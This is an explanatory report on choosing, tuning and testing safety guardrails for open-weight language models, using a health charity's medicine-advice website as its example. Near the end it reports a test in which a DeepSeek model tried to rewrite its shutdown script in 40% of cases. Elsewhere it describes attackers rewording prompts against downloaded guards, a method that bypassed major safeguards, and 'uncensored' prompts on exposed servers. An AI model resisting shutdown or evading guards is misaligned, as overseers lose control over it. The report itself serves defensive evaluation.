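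The same guard would do much better on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, where about 94% of its flags would be right. Catching more of the harm wouldn't raise the charity's figure much. If the guard caught all 100 harmful messages but still flagged 5% of the harmless ones, 17% of its flags would be right. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% while still catching 85 harmful messages would raise the figure to 46%.

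Whether 495 false alarms are too many depends on what the website does with a flagged message. If it only adds a suggestion to ask a pharmacist, the false alarms do little harm. If it blocks the message, one in 20 people with a harmless question gets no answer. If a member of staff spends two minutes on each flag, the 580 flags take more than 19 hours.

### Why two checks don't multiply

The charity checks both questions and answers, so the system has two chances to block a harmless exchange by mistake. If each check wrongly flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the errors are independent, the two together block 9.75% of them (1 − 0.95 × 0.95). If the checks tend to flag the same exchanges, the total is lower, but it can't fall below 5%.

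Checks often miss the same harmful exchanges, so adding a second one helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Two independent checks that each miss 15% of harmful exchanges would both miss only 2.25%. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes a test with 647 harmful requests, each worded three ways, from soft to blunt. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the bluntest versions and 15% of the softest. The main model answered 340 of the softest versions. Of those 340, Llama Guard 3 flagged only 4%, and gpt-oss-safeguard, the best guard in the test, flagged 55%.

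So a guard can score well by catching requests that the main model would have refused anyway. The charity should run its test messages through the whole system and count the harmful answers that reach the user, instead of multiplying the error rates of the parts.

### Choosing a threshold on one's own messages

No guard is perfect, so an operator has to decide how many errors of each kind to accept. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that for some policies, such as a ban on false mathematical statements, no program can block every forbidden text and allow every permitted one. The proof doesn't estimate how often a guard will be wrong in practice, but it supports the paper's advice to write down a tolerated error rate, along with the kind of use and attacker it applies to. The charity might accept blocking at most 1% of harmless messages from users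 who aren't trying to trick the guard.

If the guard produces a score, the charity can then set a threshold with a method that Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, tested on e-mail. It collects n harmless messages from its own users, runs them through the guard and keeps the scores. For each new message, it counts how many of the stored messages score at least as high. If that number is k, it calculates

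p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

and flags the message if p is no higher than the tolerated rate. With 999 stored messages and a limit of 1%, the guard flags a message only if nine or fewer of the stored ones score as high. This keeps the false positive rate at or below 1% on average, provided that new harmless messages resemble the stored ones. With fewer than 99 stored messages, p can never be as low as 1%, so the guard would flag nothing.

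Bista and colleagues tried this with three models that scored e-mails for spam and phishing. For Claude Sonnet 4, they first set the threshold in the usual way, by picking one that gave 1% false positives on labelled e-mails, but it gave 4% on new e-mails. Setting the threshold with 2,000 stored harmless e-mails and the formula above reduced this to 0.8%, but the share of bad e-mails caught fell from 94% to 88%.

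The loss was much larger for GPT-4o, from 89% to 56%, because its scores were too coarse. It used only ten different values, so no threshold gave a false positive rate close to 1%. A small classifier that the researchers trained produced 1,176 different scores and caught 99.5% of bad e-mails with 0.6% false positives. An operator who wants to tune a guard should therefore choose one that outputs a real probability rather than prompting a chat model for a score.

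### Putting a limit on missed harm

This method limits false alarms but not misses. To limit misses, the charity needs labelled harmful messages, and a small number gives only a rough estimate of the miss rate. If its guard misses 10 out of 100, the true miss rate could easily be higher than 10%, because those 100 messages may have been unusually easy. Using a standard calculation called the Clopper–Pearson bound, the charity can be 90% confident that the true rate is below about 15%. If the guard missed 100 out of 1,000, the limit would be about 11%.

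A guard that misses 5% of harmful messages has about a 10% chance (0.95^45) of catching 45 in a row. So catching all 45 harmful messages in a test is enough to be 90% confident that a guard's true miss rate is below 5%.

Trying many versions and keeping the best one spoils this reasoning, because one of them may have done well by luck. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, correct for it. Their November 2026 work deals with guards that only answer "block" or "allow". There is no score to put a threshold on, so they change the guard's written instructions instead. The simpler of their two methods has four steps:

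1. Use one set of labelled messages to write 20 versions of the instructions.
2. Run all 20 on a second set that played no part in the writing.
3. Calculate the limit on each version's miss rate. To be 90% confident about all 20 together, allow each one only a 0.5% chance of being wrong instead of 10%.
4. Discard the versions whose limit is too high, and keep the remaining one that lets through the most harmless messages.

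If no version passes, the method returns nothing, which happened in four of the 12 prompt-injection tests. The second method uses the results to rewrite the instructions, but restricts what the rewriting model can learn from the second set. It found an acceptable version in all 12 tests. The table shows the second method's results with GPT-5.4-mini as the guard checking documents for hidden instructions.

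| Highest miss rate allowed | Miss rate on new examples | Harmless texts let through |
|---|---|---|
| No limit (starting instructions) | 38% | 93% |
| 30% | 18% | 89% |
| 20% | 14% | 85% |
| 10% | 1% | 78% |

The miss rate stayed within the limit each time, but the strictest setting blocked 22% of harmless texts. The charity could use the same approach to choose between versions of its policy for gpt-oss-safeguard.

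The guarantee covers only new messages like those in the test. It doesn't cover new kinds of attack, or an attacker who keeps rewording a message until it gets through. Jawad and colleagues simulated such an attacker with 30 starting attacks. Against instructions from a popular optimisation tool, a rewording succeeded within 40 tries for 80% of the attacks. The version with the 10% limit missed at most 7% after 100 tries, though this result wasn't mathematically guaranteed.

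The calculations take little skill. Setting a false positive limit requires only sorting and counting. A spreadsheet can calculate the 90% upper confidence limit on the miss rate with BETA.INV(0.9, k+1, m−k), where k is the number of misses out of m harmful messages. The automatic rewriting requires a programmer who is comfortable running experiments.

Getting good examples is harder. If 1% of the charity's messages are harmful, someone has to read about 10,000 to find 100 harmful ones. Reading only the messages the guard flagged would be quicker but would leave out every harmful message it missed. Staff could write harmful examples themselves, but the result would cover only the kinds of harm they thought of. A reasonable compromise is to measure the false positive rate on real messages and the miss rate on a mixture of real and written ones, and to treat the miss rate as a rough guide.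 Someone who knows about medicines has to check both sets of labels. If two such people often disagree, the policy probably needs rewriting before anyone adjusts the guard.

### Whether open guards create false confidence

When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, some experts worried that publishing a guard would make it easier to bypass. In Nolan's *OpenAI’s new safety tools* (2025), David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the Canadian research institute Mila, says that releasing such models "can help attackers as well as defenders". An attacker can download the guard and use software to try hundreds of thousands of prompts on it, and no company can see the attempts or close the attacker's account. Prompts found this way sometimes work on closed models too. Businesses that have installed the guard may also believe they are better protected than they are.

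Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute replies that sharing defences may cause trouble at first but leads to stronger ones in the long run, because more people can find and fix weaknesses. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford thinks determined attackers will succeed anyway. His group found by chance a method that got past all the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. He thinks open guards are still useful against people who try less hard.

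For the charity, Trager's argument is probably stronger. Most of its users want help with their medicines and won't put in the time to attack a copy of its guard. An organisation that attracts skilled attackers has more reason to worry. It can keep its policy and threshold private to make an attacker's copy less exact, but it shouldn't rely on that secrecy.

A closed guard can also give false confidence. In tests by Jawad and colleagues, Google's closed Model Armor service missed 94% of the instructions hidden in documents. PIGuard, an open classifier, missed 15% and correctly let through 86% of the harmless documents. Outsiders can test a closed service too, but with an open guard the charity can be sure it is running the version it tested.

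The case for open guards is weaker when it comes to repairing them. Someone has to retrain the guard and publish the new version, and every operator then has to install it and set the threshold again. Operators who never test or update an open guard get few of the benefits that Mavroudis describes, while attackers can still study the old version.

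## What people who do not program can do

Someone has to choose, install and test a guard, and many people who run open-weight models can't write code. What they need depends on who else uses the model. For someone who only chats with a model on her own laptop, a guardrail can prevent some bad advice or unpleasant text, and if it fails, only she is affected. The pharmacist who advises the health charity has a harder problem because strangers rely on the model's answers. She knows what it shouldn't tell a patient, but she can't easily check whether the system enforces this. A parent who sets up a model for a teenager faces some of both problems.

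### Switching on a host's filter

The easiest route is to rent the model from a company that also runs a filter. Cloudflare sells a gateway that sits between a website and the model it uses. Liao's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* (February 2025) promised customers that they could turn on the gateway's guardrails "with just a few clicks". The steps in Cloudflare's *Set up Guardrails* are nearly that simple.

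Other hosts have different defaults. Microsoft assigns a filter to almost every model it sells through Foundry, its service for running models and agents. Fireworks AI applies none and leaves customers to add their own, according to its *Model guardrails*.

| Host | On from the start? | What the customer does | What still needs a programmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's gateway | No | Flips a switch, then chooses "flag", "ignore" or "block" for each kind of harm | Sending the website's traffic through the gateway and handling blocked messages |
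| Microsoft Foundry | Yes | Adjusts the checks in a step-by-step form and tries them in a chat window | Connecting the website to the model and handling blocked messages |
| Fireworks AI | No | Chooses a guard such as Llama Guard, or another company's gateway | Connecting the guard or gateway |

When Cloudflare blocks something, it sends the website an error code, 2016 for a question or 2017 for an answer. A programmer has to write the code that turns this into a message for the user. Without it, a person who asks about an overdose may see only a generic error.

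Streamed answers are a bigger problem. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* describes two addresses to which a website can send requests. At one, Cloudflare holds back the whole answer until it has checked it. At the other, it checks a streamed answer and logs the result, but the user receives the text even if the check flags it. The pharmacist could set every category to "block" without knowing which address her website uses. Cloudflare also checks only the question if it can't identify the type of model.

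When the guard doesn't respond, Cloudflare stops the message if the customer has set any category to "block", but lets it through unchecked if the categories are set only to flag.

The filter combines Llama Guard 3 8B, using 13 of its 14 categories, with a separate check for prompt injection. Cloudflare estimates that Llama Guard adds about half a second to a typical request. Llama Guard missed more than a third of the harmful messages in two of the comparisons described earlier, although one of those was in Russian, which is not one of its eight supported languages.

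For the charity, the closest category is "specialized advice". The pharmacist can flag, ignore or block content in that category, but she can't set it to allow facts from a leaflet but not personal advice. Liao wrote that Cloudflare planned to let customers create their own categories and to add protection against prompt injection. The current list includes prompt injection but no custom categories.

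Foundry gives a non-programmer quicker feedback. The user fills in a form to choose a risk, where to look for it (such as in the user's message or the model's answer), and whether to block it or only note it. A button then opens a chat window, where the user can send test messages and see which check stopped them. Microsoft estimates that each place checked adds 50 to 100 milliseconds of delay. The pharmacist would need owner's rights over the charity's account, which an organisation may hesitate to grant.

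The severity settings could mislead someone who does not program. A check set to "Low" flags anything of low severity or worse, while one set to "High" flags only the most severe content, so Low should be the strictest setting. However, Microsoft labels Low "least restrictive" and High "most restrictive". If the definitions are right, a user who trusted the labels and picked High would get the weakest filter other than none at all. The user could catch the mistake by sending a few mildly offensive test messages in the chat window.

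A guardrail on an agent also replaces the one on its model, so any stricter settings on the model stop applying. In the older version of the portal, the default filter works only when the website calls the model through one particular interface, according to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*. The pharmacist would have to ask a programmer which interface the charity uses.

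### Programs for a personal computer

A person who downloads a chat program usually gets only the model's built-in safeguards. In 2025, guidance for users of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, stated that Ollama had no guardrails of its own and suggested adding safety instructions to the prompt or writing checks in Python. LM Studio, which is similar to Ollama and has a graphical interface, has a setting called "guardrails", but it only stops people from loading a model too big for their computer's memory.

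Both programs can run gpt-oss-safeguard, but the command in Ollama's *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) only starts the guard as a second model, and nothing passes the first model's messages to it. The laptop owner could paste in a doubtful answer along with a policy and ask for a verdict, which might be useful now and then but wouldn't filter answers automatically.

Open WebUI, a free program for chatting with local models in a web browser, comes closer. Its community site offers hundreds of add-ons. According to Open WebUI, users can install one just by clicking "Import", without running commands or restarting. Some add-ons are filters, which can change a message before it reaches the model, or change the answer as it streams or once it is complete.

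An add-on is a program, and Open WebUI warns people not to import any that they don't understand, because "running unknown code is ALWAYS a risk". Most people who want a one-click filter can't follow this advice, so they can only decide whether to trust whoever wrote the add-on.

A filter can also defeat the purpose of running a model at home for privacy. A 2024 version of a moderation filter on Open WebUI's community site sends text to OpenAI's moderation service by default, which requires an OpenAI key. Users can change the address in the filter's settings, but they would first need a compatible guard running somewhere else.

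An adult chatting alone can often reasonably do without a filter. A parent has more reason to want one and would probably find a hosted service easier to set up.

### Builders with ready-made checks

Visual builders let people assemble an agent from menus and blocks, and some include guardrails. UiPath, whose software automates office work, added three in May 2026, for harmful content, leaks of intellectual property, and attempts to trick the agent. According to UiPath's *May 2026* (2026), users can turn them on in the agent's settings, though all three were in public preview. The harmful-content check runs on the same Microsoft service as Foundry's filter and covers the same four subjects (hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence), so it wouldn't recognise bad advice about medicines either.

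A product that offers a guard may not run it until someone turns it on. In BionicGPT, a chat platform for organisations, the user has to add Llama Guard on the models screen and set its type to "Guard", according to BionicGPT's *Guard Models*. The software described in QAnswer's *LLM Guardrails* comes with a version of Llama Guard 3, but a server setting called "guardrail disabled" is "true" by default, so whoever runs the server has to change it to "false".

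Some builders let users write their own rules. Cloudera's *Guardrail categories* lists three options: filters that look for text patterns, a second model that scores text against written criteria, and custom checks in Python. The pharmacist could probably set up only the scoring model by herself. The gateway in *Guardrails* also accepts criteria in plain language, but the check blocks nothing until someone attaches it to a separate rule.

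### Whether experts can write the policy

The pharmacist can put what she knows into written criteria. OpenAI lists "policy crafters" among the intended users of gpt-oss-safeguard, and expects the format to be familiar to people who have written policies for human teams. She still needs somebody to run the model and connect it to the website. The bigger uncertainty is whether an expert with no technical background can write rules that a model will follow.

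For *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2026) first spent 15 weeks observing workshops in which nine mental health experts drafted policies for OpenAI. The experts had no model that followed their rules, so they couldn't tell whether the rules worked. One pointed out that a rule that seems good "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize". They could have tried some of their ideas on public chatbots, but the researchers never saw anyone do it. The experts also spent a lot of time arguing about wording.

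Feng and colleagues then built PolicyPad, a tool that puts a shared document beside a set of sample conversations. Experts write rules together in the document, and each can test them privately on the model Llama 3.3 70B, which receives them as standing instructions. If the group dislikes an answer, they can rewrite it together, and another model suggests a rule that would lead to an answer closer to theirs. Each time they save the policy, the tool generates new answers for all the sample conversations.

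Ten mental health experts and twelve legal experts tested PolicyPad in eight groups of two to four. In a 90-minute session, each group spent 25 minutes with PolicyPad and 25 minutes with a simpler tool that had only the shared document and a chat window. They wrote rules about the model's tone with one tool and about its hard limits with the other.

The researchers then compared the groups' rules with published policies, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Of the rules written with PolicyPad, 40 (51.9%) contained something new, as did 10 (18.2%) of those written with the simpler tool.

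Some of the rules might not have occurred to a programmer. One legal group wanted the model to answer "what can I do" questions but refer "what should I do" questions to a lawyer. The charity needs a similar line between general information and personal advice. Another group wanted the model to find out the user's jurisdiction before giving a full answer. A mental health group wanted crisis numbers to appear with little surrounding text, since a person in distress may not read it.

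But new rules aren't necessarily better. When experts rated policies written by another group in their field, the two tools did equally well. Two members of the research team judged which rules were new, and at first they agreed only moderately.

The groups also accepted every rule the AI suggested, and one participant liked the suggestions even when they "weren't necessarily dead on". The suggestions may have been good, or the groups may have accepted them uncritically because they had only 25 minutes to write a policy.

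The study can't show how such policies would work in a real service. Feng and colleagues describe them as rough prototypes, meant to gather experts' views. The groups judged them by reading the model's answers to a few sample conversations. Nobody measured how often the model broke the rules or blocked harmless questions, and no users tried to get around the rules. The rules were instructions to the main model, and no separate guard enforced them, so a user who persuaded the model to ignore its instructions would get past them.

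An organisation that uses this method would also have to settle disagreements between its experts. The mental health experts disagreed about whether a model should act like a therapist, and the legal experts disagreed about whether it should suggest what the user should do next. If the charity consulted two pharmacists, they might also recommend different policies.

### Letting a model draft the rules

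Many organisations have already written down what their software should do, so a model could look for the rules in those documents. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) tried this in *Policy-as-Prompt* with two internal systems at the data storage company Pure Storage, one for human resources and one for a security team. A model reads the design documents and code and picks out the sentences that limit what the system should accept or produce. A second AI checks each rule, and the method adds examples from the documents. The rules become a prompt for a guard, and security engineers approve the prompt, reject it or send it back for changes.

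The models missed many of the rules that security engineers had listed for comparison. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53% of the rules for the human resources system and 19% of those for the security system. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b found 18% and 6%. These models are old now, and newer ones would probably do better.

The engineers asked for changes to both policies but, according to Kholkar and Ahuja, deployed them with only minimal changes. This is surprising given how many rules were missing. The engineers may have overlooked the missing rules because it is easier to spot a bad rule on the page than to think of one that isn't there.

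Kholkar and Ahuja then tested the guards on 100 inputs and 100 outputs for each system. The table shows the share each model classified correctly.

| Model used as the guard | Human resources: inputs / outputs | Security: inputs / outputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% / 71% | 70% / 68% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66% / 59% | 66% / 61% |
| Gemma 1B | 40% / 32% | 42% / 41% |

The Gemma guard was less accurate than tossing a coin, which would be right about half the time. Kholkar and Ahuja think GPT-4o's results are good enough for a first line of defence, with people reviewing unclear cases. Whether they are good enough depends on which mistakes GPT-4o makes, because 70% accuracy could mean many missed attacks, many employees wrongly blocked, or some of each.

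One of their examples suggests that subject experts should review the rules too. The human resources guard allows "Update my address on Workday" but blocks "My address is 21 Victoria St" because it contains personal information. An employee could therefore ask for a change of address but not give the new one. A human resources manager would probably notice this problem sooner than a security engineer.

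### Asking a coding agent to build it

The pharmacist could also describe the guardrail to an AI coding agent and have it write the code. Current agents can plan a task, run commands and edit several files with little help, and the charity's two checks are a small job, so she would probably get code that runs. But if she can't read the code, she can judge it only by how the website behaves, and some faults stay hidden for a long time. For example, if the guard lets everything through when it crashes, the website will seem to work properly until a crash happens.

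People who build other software by prompting have the same problem. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 266 publications on this practice up to September 2026, including blogs and company reports, and counted 272 reports of safeguards, such as automated tests and human review. Of these, 149 only recommended the safeguard, 85 described someone using it, and 38 evaluated it.

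Sixteen of the 38 evaluations found a benefit, eight had mixed results, four found that the safeguard failed or left the problem in place, and ten gave no separate result for it. In one of the failures, the code passed its functional tests but still had security problems. So a guardrail may not work even when an agent correctly reports that all tests passed.

These safeguards check code that an AI has written, not the messages in a chat. The review therefore does not show how often coding agents install a chat guardrail correctly or test it well. Researchers could study this directly and fairly easily by asking several agents to add the same guard to the same website. They could then count how many of the finished sites blocked a fixed set of messages, both with the guard on and with it switched off.

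The pharmacist can do a small version of this. She can ask the agent to stop the guard, then send a question through the website herself. If she gets a normal answer, the website is failing open. She should also try every page or app that uses the model, because the agent may have protected only one of them.

Later changes need the same tests. Cloudflare warns that if a program updates its gateway's settings and leaves out the guardrail settings, the update turns the guardrails off and deletes their configuration. If the charity asks an agent to raise the limit on how many questions the website accepts, and the agent sends only the new limit, it will also remove the filter. The website would keep working, and the pharmacist might not find out until she next sent a message that the filter should have blocked.

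### What the charity gives up by using a host

A host that runs both the model and the filter saves the charity most of this work, but it reduces privacy because users' questions go to another company. Cloudflare logs every request, including those that pass the checks. Liao presents these logs as an advantage because they let customers see what people ask and how the model responds. For the charity, they could become the large store of medical details it wanted to avoid, so it would have to find out what the logs contain and how long Cloudflare keeps them.

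It also loses some control over what gets filtered, because the ready-made filters don't cover its rule about medicine advice. Foundry's customers can adjust the main filters, but only those Microsoft has approved can turn them off. A charity that answers questions about self-harm or sexual health might often trigger these filters. If changing the settings doesn't stop the false alarms, Microsoft advises contacting its support team.

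The host can also change the guard. Cloudflare says it may update the underlying model, which could alter what the filter blocks even if the charity changes no settings. With an open guard, the charity would decide when to update.

These losses matter most to operators who would use the freedom they are giving up. If nobody at the charity will maintain a guard, a host's filter is better than a homemade one that no longer works. If the charity can pay a programmer for a few days of work and occasional maintenance, it would probably do better to have the pharmacist write a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard and the programmer install it. Either way, the pharmacist would need time to read test answers and mark the wrong ones.

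## What developers release and what operators run

An operator who decides to run a guard starts with whatever the main model's developer has published. Most of the big developers offer a guard model as a separate download. Someone who downloads Alibaba's Qwen, for example, still has to find Qwen3Guard, choose a size and connect it.

Some developers also publish a usage policy listing what people may not do with the main model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how the four developers in this table handle theirs.

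| Developer | Guard model | Usage policy for the main model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama Guard, Llama Prompt Guard | Part of the Llama licence |
| Google | ShieldGemma | Separate document, mentioned in model cards |
| Alibaba | Qwen3Guard | Separate document, not mentioned in model cards |
| DeepSeek | None supplied with the weights | Attached to DeepSeek's own licence, which covers only some of its models |

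A usage policy doesn't block anything, so the health charity could at most borrow from it when writing rules for its own guard. Instructions for operators are more useful. OpenAI's guide explains how to run gpt-oss-safeguard and write a policy for it, and NVIDIA documents both its guards and the framework that connects them to a main model. Meta and Google publish the prompt formats their guards use. These instructions mostly cover the guard, so the charity still has to find out which mistakes its main model tends to make.

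### How two developers decide whether to release weights

Developers learn a lot about a model's mistakes by testing it before release. DeepSeek and the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab have both explained how they use such tests to decide whether to publish a model's weights.

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes releasing powerful models in stages. The company could first offer a model through a monitored API, let customers fine-tune it on the company's machines, or give vetted security researchers early access. At each stage it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. During the early stages, the company can still watch for misuse and withdraw the model while others build defences. The company acknowledges that anyone given access to build defences could also misuse the model.

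The company had recently published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Before release, it ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the models to find out how dangerous they could become. One test paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. Handshake AI, one of the four outside organisations, tested how Inkling treated vulnerable people, including those asking about suicide or eating disorders.

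Detailed results from tests like these could show the charity which languages and subjects need an extra check. But the company wanted to know whether releasing the models would add much risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, and it concluded that this was unlikely. That conclusion may be a good reason to publish the weights, but an operator can't use it to decide what to filter.

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its release policy on December 3, 2026. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by the next day, so it's unclear whether the policy is final. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. In each area, DeepSeek would compare a new model with the strongest existing ones and assign it one of three levels.

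| Level | Ability in one risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Routine evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Further risk analysis, safety measures, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Risk analysis that documents a sufficient safety margin |

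DeepSeek would test every candidate for open release without the filters, which protect only its online service. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), DeepSeek's policy also prioritizes, at level L2, safety measures that keep working after release. Optional filters would therefore count for little in the release decision, which seems right because DeepSeek can't know whether each operator will install them.

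In a recent test, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script for shutting it down in 40% of cases without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Someone who downloads the weights and adds no guardrails gets the model with the 40% rate. The guardrails' effect could be quite different for other problems, such as bad medical advice.

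Both companies compare new models with existing open ones, but the total risk can grow a lot over several releases even if each model is only slightly riskier than the last. Thinking Machines Lab partly allows for this by also asking whether a model's other features, such as how easily people can customise it, make harm easier. DeepSeek's policy requires staff to record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. However, DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits and, according to ChinaTechNews, does not promise to publish its full analysis for the most capable models.

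DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every release, listing intended uses and known limitations, summarising the test results, and explaining why it decided to publish the model. It also argues that open weights let operators build defences that suit them, but it leaves that work to the operators. It names licence terms as another safeguard, although ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which allows any use.

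Alibaba and Tencent, two other Chinese developers, have announced that they will also make their advanced models less able to carry out cyberattacks, 观察者网 reports. If this works, it could offer some protection against people who would never install a filter.

### What model cards tell an operator

A model card is the page that describes a model on a site such as Hugging Face. Operators usually read it first, and often read nothing else. Chae and colleagues examined the cards of the 500 models on Hugging Face with the most downloads on January 11, 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a card, 425 (85.0%) had an explicit licence, 376 (75.2%) had fields about safety, and 106 (21.2%) had a usage policy.

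The last figure depends on what counts as having a policy. Chae and colleagues left out Alibaba's policy because neither the model cards nor the licences for Qwen mention it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the 500, so including them would nearly double the figure, to about 40%. Leaving them out makes sense if the figure is meant to show what operators know, because few people will follow a policy that the model's own page doesn't mention.

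The figure for safety fields is more likely to mislead. The researchers searched the cards for words connected with a US government list of AI risks. Information security came up most often (288 models), followed by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers (256) and harmful bias (183). But a word search counts a disclaimer the same as a careful test, and the researchers found that safety sections often relied on broad warnings such as "may generate harmful content". Those sections did not cover how the model was tested, how it failed, or what kind of attack made it less safe.

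A warning like that applies to almost every chat model, so it can't help the charity choose a guardrail. Suppose the developer had instead reported in the model card that the model gave personal dosing advice in 12 of 200 test conversations, mostly after the user claimed to be a nurse. The charity would then know it needed a guard that could follow a rule about medicines, and that its own tests should include people who claim to be nurses. It would also want to know whether the developer had tested the quantised version, since it may be running that one.

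Cards also rarely list the other models used in a model's training. Developers often train a new model on an older model's output, or use an older model to grade the new one's answers. Chae and colleagues worry that operators can't tell where a model's safety behaviour came from. This could also affect the choice of guard, because if the charity's main model and its guard were both trained using the same older model, they may share some blind spots.

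Choosing a popular model doesn't help either, because downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related words the model cards contained. The developer mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google used many safety-related words, while Qwen's used few.

Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would cover a model's origins, its safety training and the results of realistic tests. They also want standard usage policies and licences that make those policies binding. Of the models, 61.4% have permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which grant such broad rights that a separate policy may have no legal force. The card is the most useful of these proposals for someone choosing a guardrail. A stricter licence might let a developer sue an operator who broke the usage policy, but it wouldn't stop a bad answer from reaching a patient.

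### Who has legal duties

The main rules on advanced models in the EU and California apply only to developers of the largest models. Chae and colleagues explain that the safety-risk disclosure duties in the EU's AI Act mainly concern models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, and those in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act mainly concern models trained with more than 10^26. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* likewise describes the EU's systemic-risk duties as obligations on providers of the most advanced models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter per token, so a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^23. That is less than a tenth of the EU threshold, so even the developer of the charity's model would probably have none of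 these duties. The rules for advanced models don't require an operator like the charity to install a guardrail, but operators can have other obligations. For example, ChinaTechNews notes that organisations covered by the AI Act may need to test downloaded weights themselves before using them in high-risk applications.

### How many open models reach production

With so little pressure from model developers or the law, operators mostly decide for themselves what to run. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports on a survey that the research company ran with Mozilla in May 2026 of 1,494 developers worldwide who were adding AI to their applications. Of these, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and 50% used both.

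Using a model in a trial is much easier than running it "in production", where real customers or staff depend on it. Among developers who used open models, 51% ran them in production, compared with 63% of those who used closed models. So about 40% of everyone in the survey ran an open model in production (0.79 × 0.51), and about 45% ran a closed one (0.71 × 0.63).

Among the 954 professional developers in the survey, the share in production for closed models rose from 54% at businesses with 2 to 50 employees to 73% at those with more than 1,000. For open models, it stayed between 53% and 57%.

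In a comment quoted by Mozilla, SlashData's Álvaro Ruiz Cubero says "missing infrastructure", such as better ways to host and update models, is holding open models back. SlashData concludes that money and in-house expertise are not the obstacle, because large companies have more of both and put more closed models into production, but not more open ones.

I think this claims more than the evidence supports. Large companies have more engineers, but they also have more users to serve, more old systems to connect to and more legal review to pass. Extra skill could help a lot and still not improve the overall results if the work gets harder at the same rate.

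Large companies can also afford to avoid the problem by paying for a closed model. A bank might try an open model and find that it works, but then buy a closed one because it comes with support and filters. The bank's developers would count as using an open model without running it in production, even if they were able to.

The difficulties that developers reported also suggest that skill and money are obstacles. Some of the most common were deploying and scaling a model, maintaining it, and managing the infrastructure and its costs. Better tools would reduce the skill needed for this work, so the shortages of tools and skill are partly the same problem. Given the survey results, a bigger budget alone is unlikely to solve it.

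In small organisations, closed and open models reach production at almost the same rate (54% for closed and at least 53% for open), so open weights don't seem to put a small business with a developer at a special disadvantage. The charity's pharmacist has no developer, so a survey of developers is weak evidence about her situation.

SlashData's published summary includes no figures on guardrails, so it's unclear from the summary whether a model in production has several checks around it or none. Filters are not among the common difficulties it lists, which could mean that developers find them easy to add or that few try.

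### What runs on exposed machines

Researchers can also find out what operators run by scanning the internet for their machines. SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, and Censys, a company that scans the internet, searched for computers running Ollama that anyone could reach. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet.

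SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* counted 175,108 publicly reachable machines running open-weight models through Ollama, across 130 countries, over 293 days. Many appeared only briefly, and the scanners saw 36% of them just once. A persistent group of about 23,000 produced most of the activity.

| What the scan found | Machines |
|---|---|
| Model with 8 to 14 billion parameters | 26% |
| Most popular 4-bit format | 48% |
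| Model that can request tools | 48% |
| Model that reasons before answering | 26% |
| Model that can read images | 22% |
| Standard prompt that removes safety instructions | At least 201 machines (about 0.1%) |

Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common, with smaller ones close behind. A 4-bit model in this range takes 5 to 9 GB. A home graphics card with 12 GB might also have room for a small guard, but not for gpt-oss-safeguard. Many of these operators would have to accept a less flexible guard or buy more hardware.

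SentinelLABS considers tool use the most serious risk because it could let a stranger make a model take actions as well as write text. The 48% figure probably overstates how many machines carry this risk. Ollama reports whether a model can request a tool, but another program has to carry out the request, and the scan can't detect whether one exists.

The count of 201 machines with "uncensored" prompts is a minimum, because the scan could read only the prompts that Ollama exposed. It would also miss operators who run a model with its refusals already edited out, since they don't need a special prompt. *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows the model list from one exposed machine, which had an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 alongside the ordinary one. These prompts and edited models weaken built-in safeguards, but they don't show whether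 an operator has put a filter around the model.

### Why a scan cannot count guardrails

Suppose the charity's website sends each question to a guard and then to a main model running on Ollama. If the programmer leaves Ollama's address open by mistake, a scanner can bypass the website and connect straight to the main model. It then gets the same result whether the website has an excellent guard or none. If the programmer closes the address, the scanner doesn't find the charity.

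The scan therefore covers only people who left a machine open, by accident or on purpose. They may be more careless than other operators, and many are probably hobbyists. SentinelLABS is right that these machines lack the filters and monitoring of a commercial platform, but we can't tell from that how many operators added their own.

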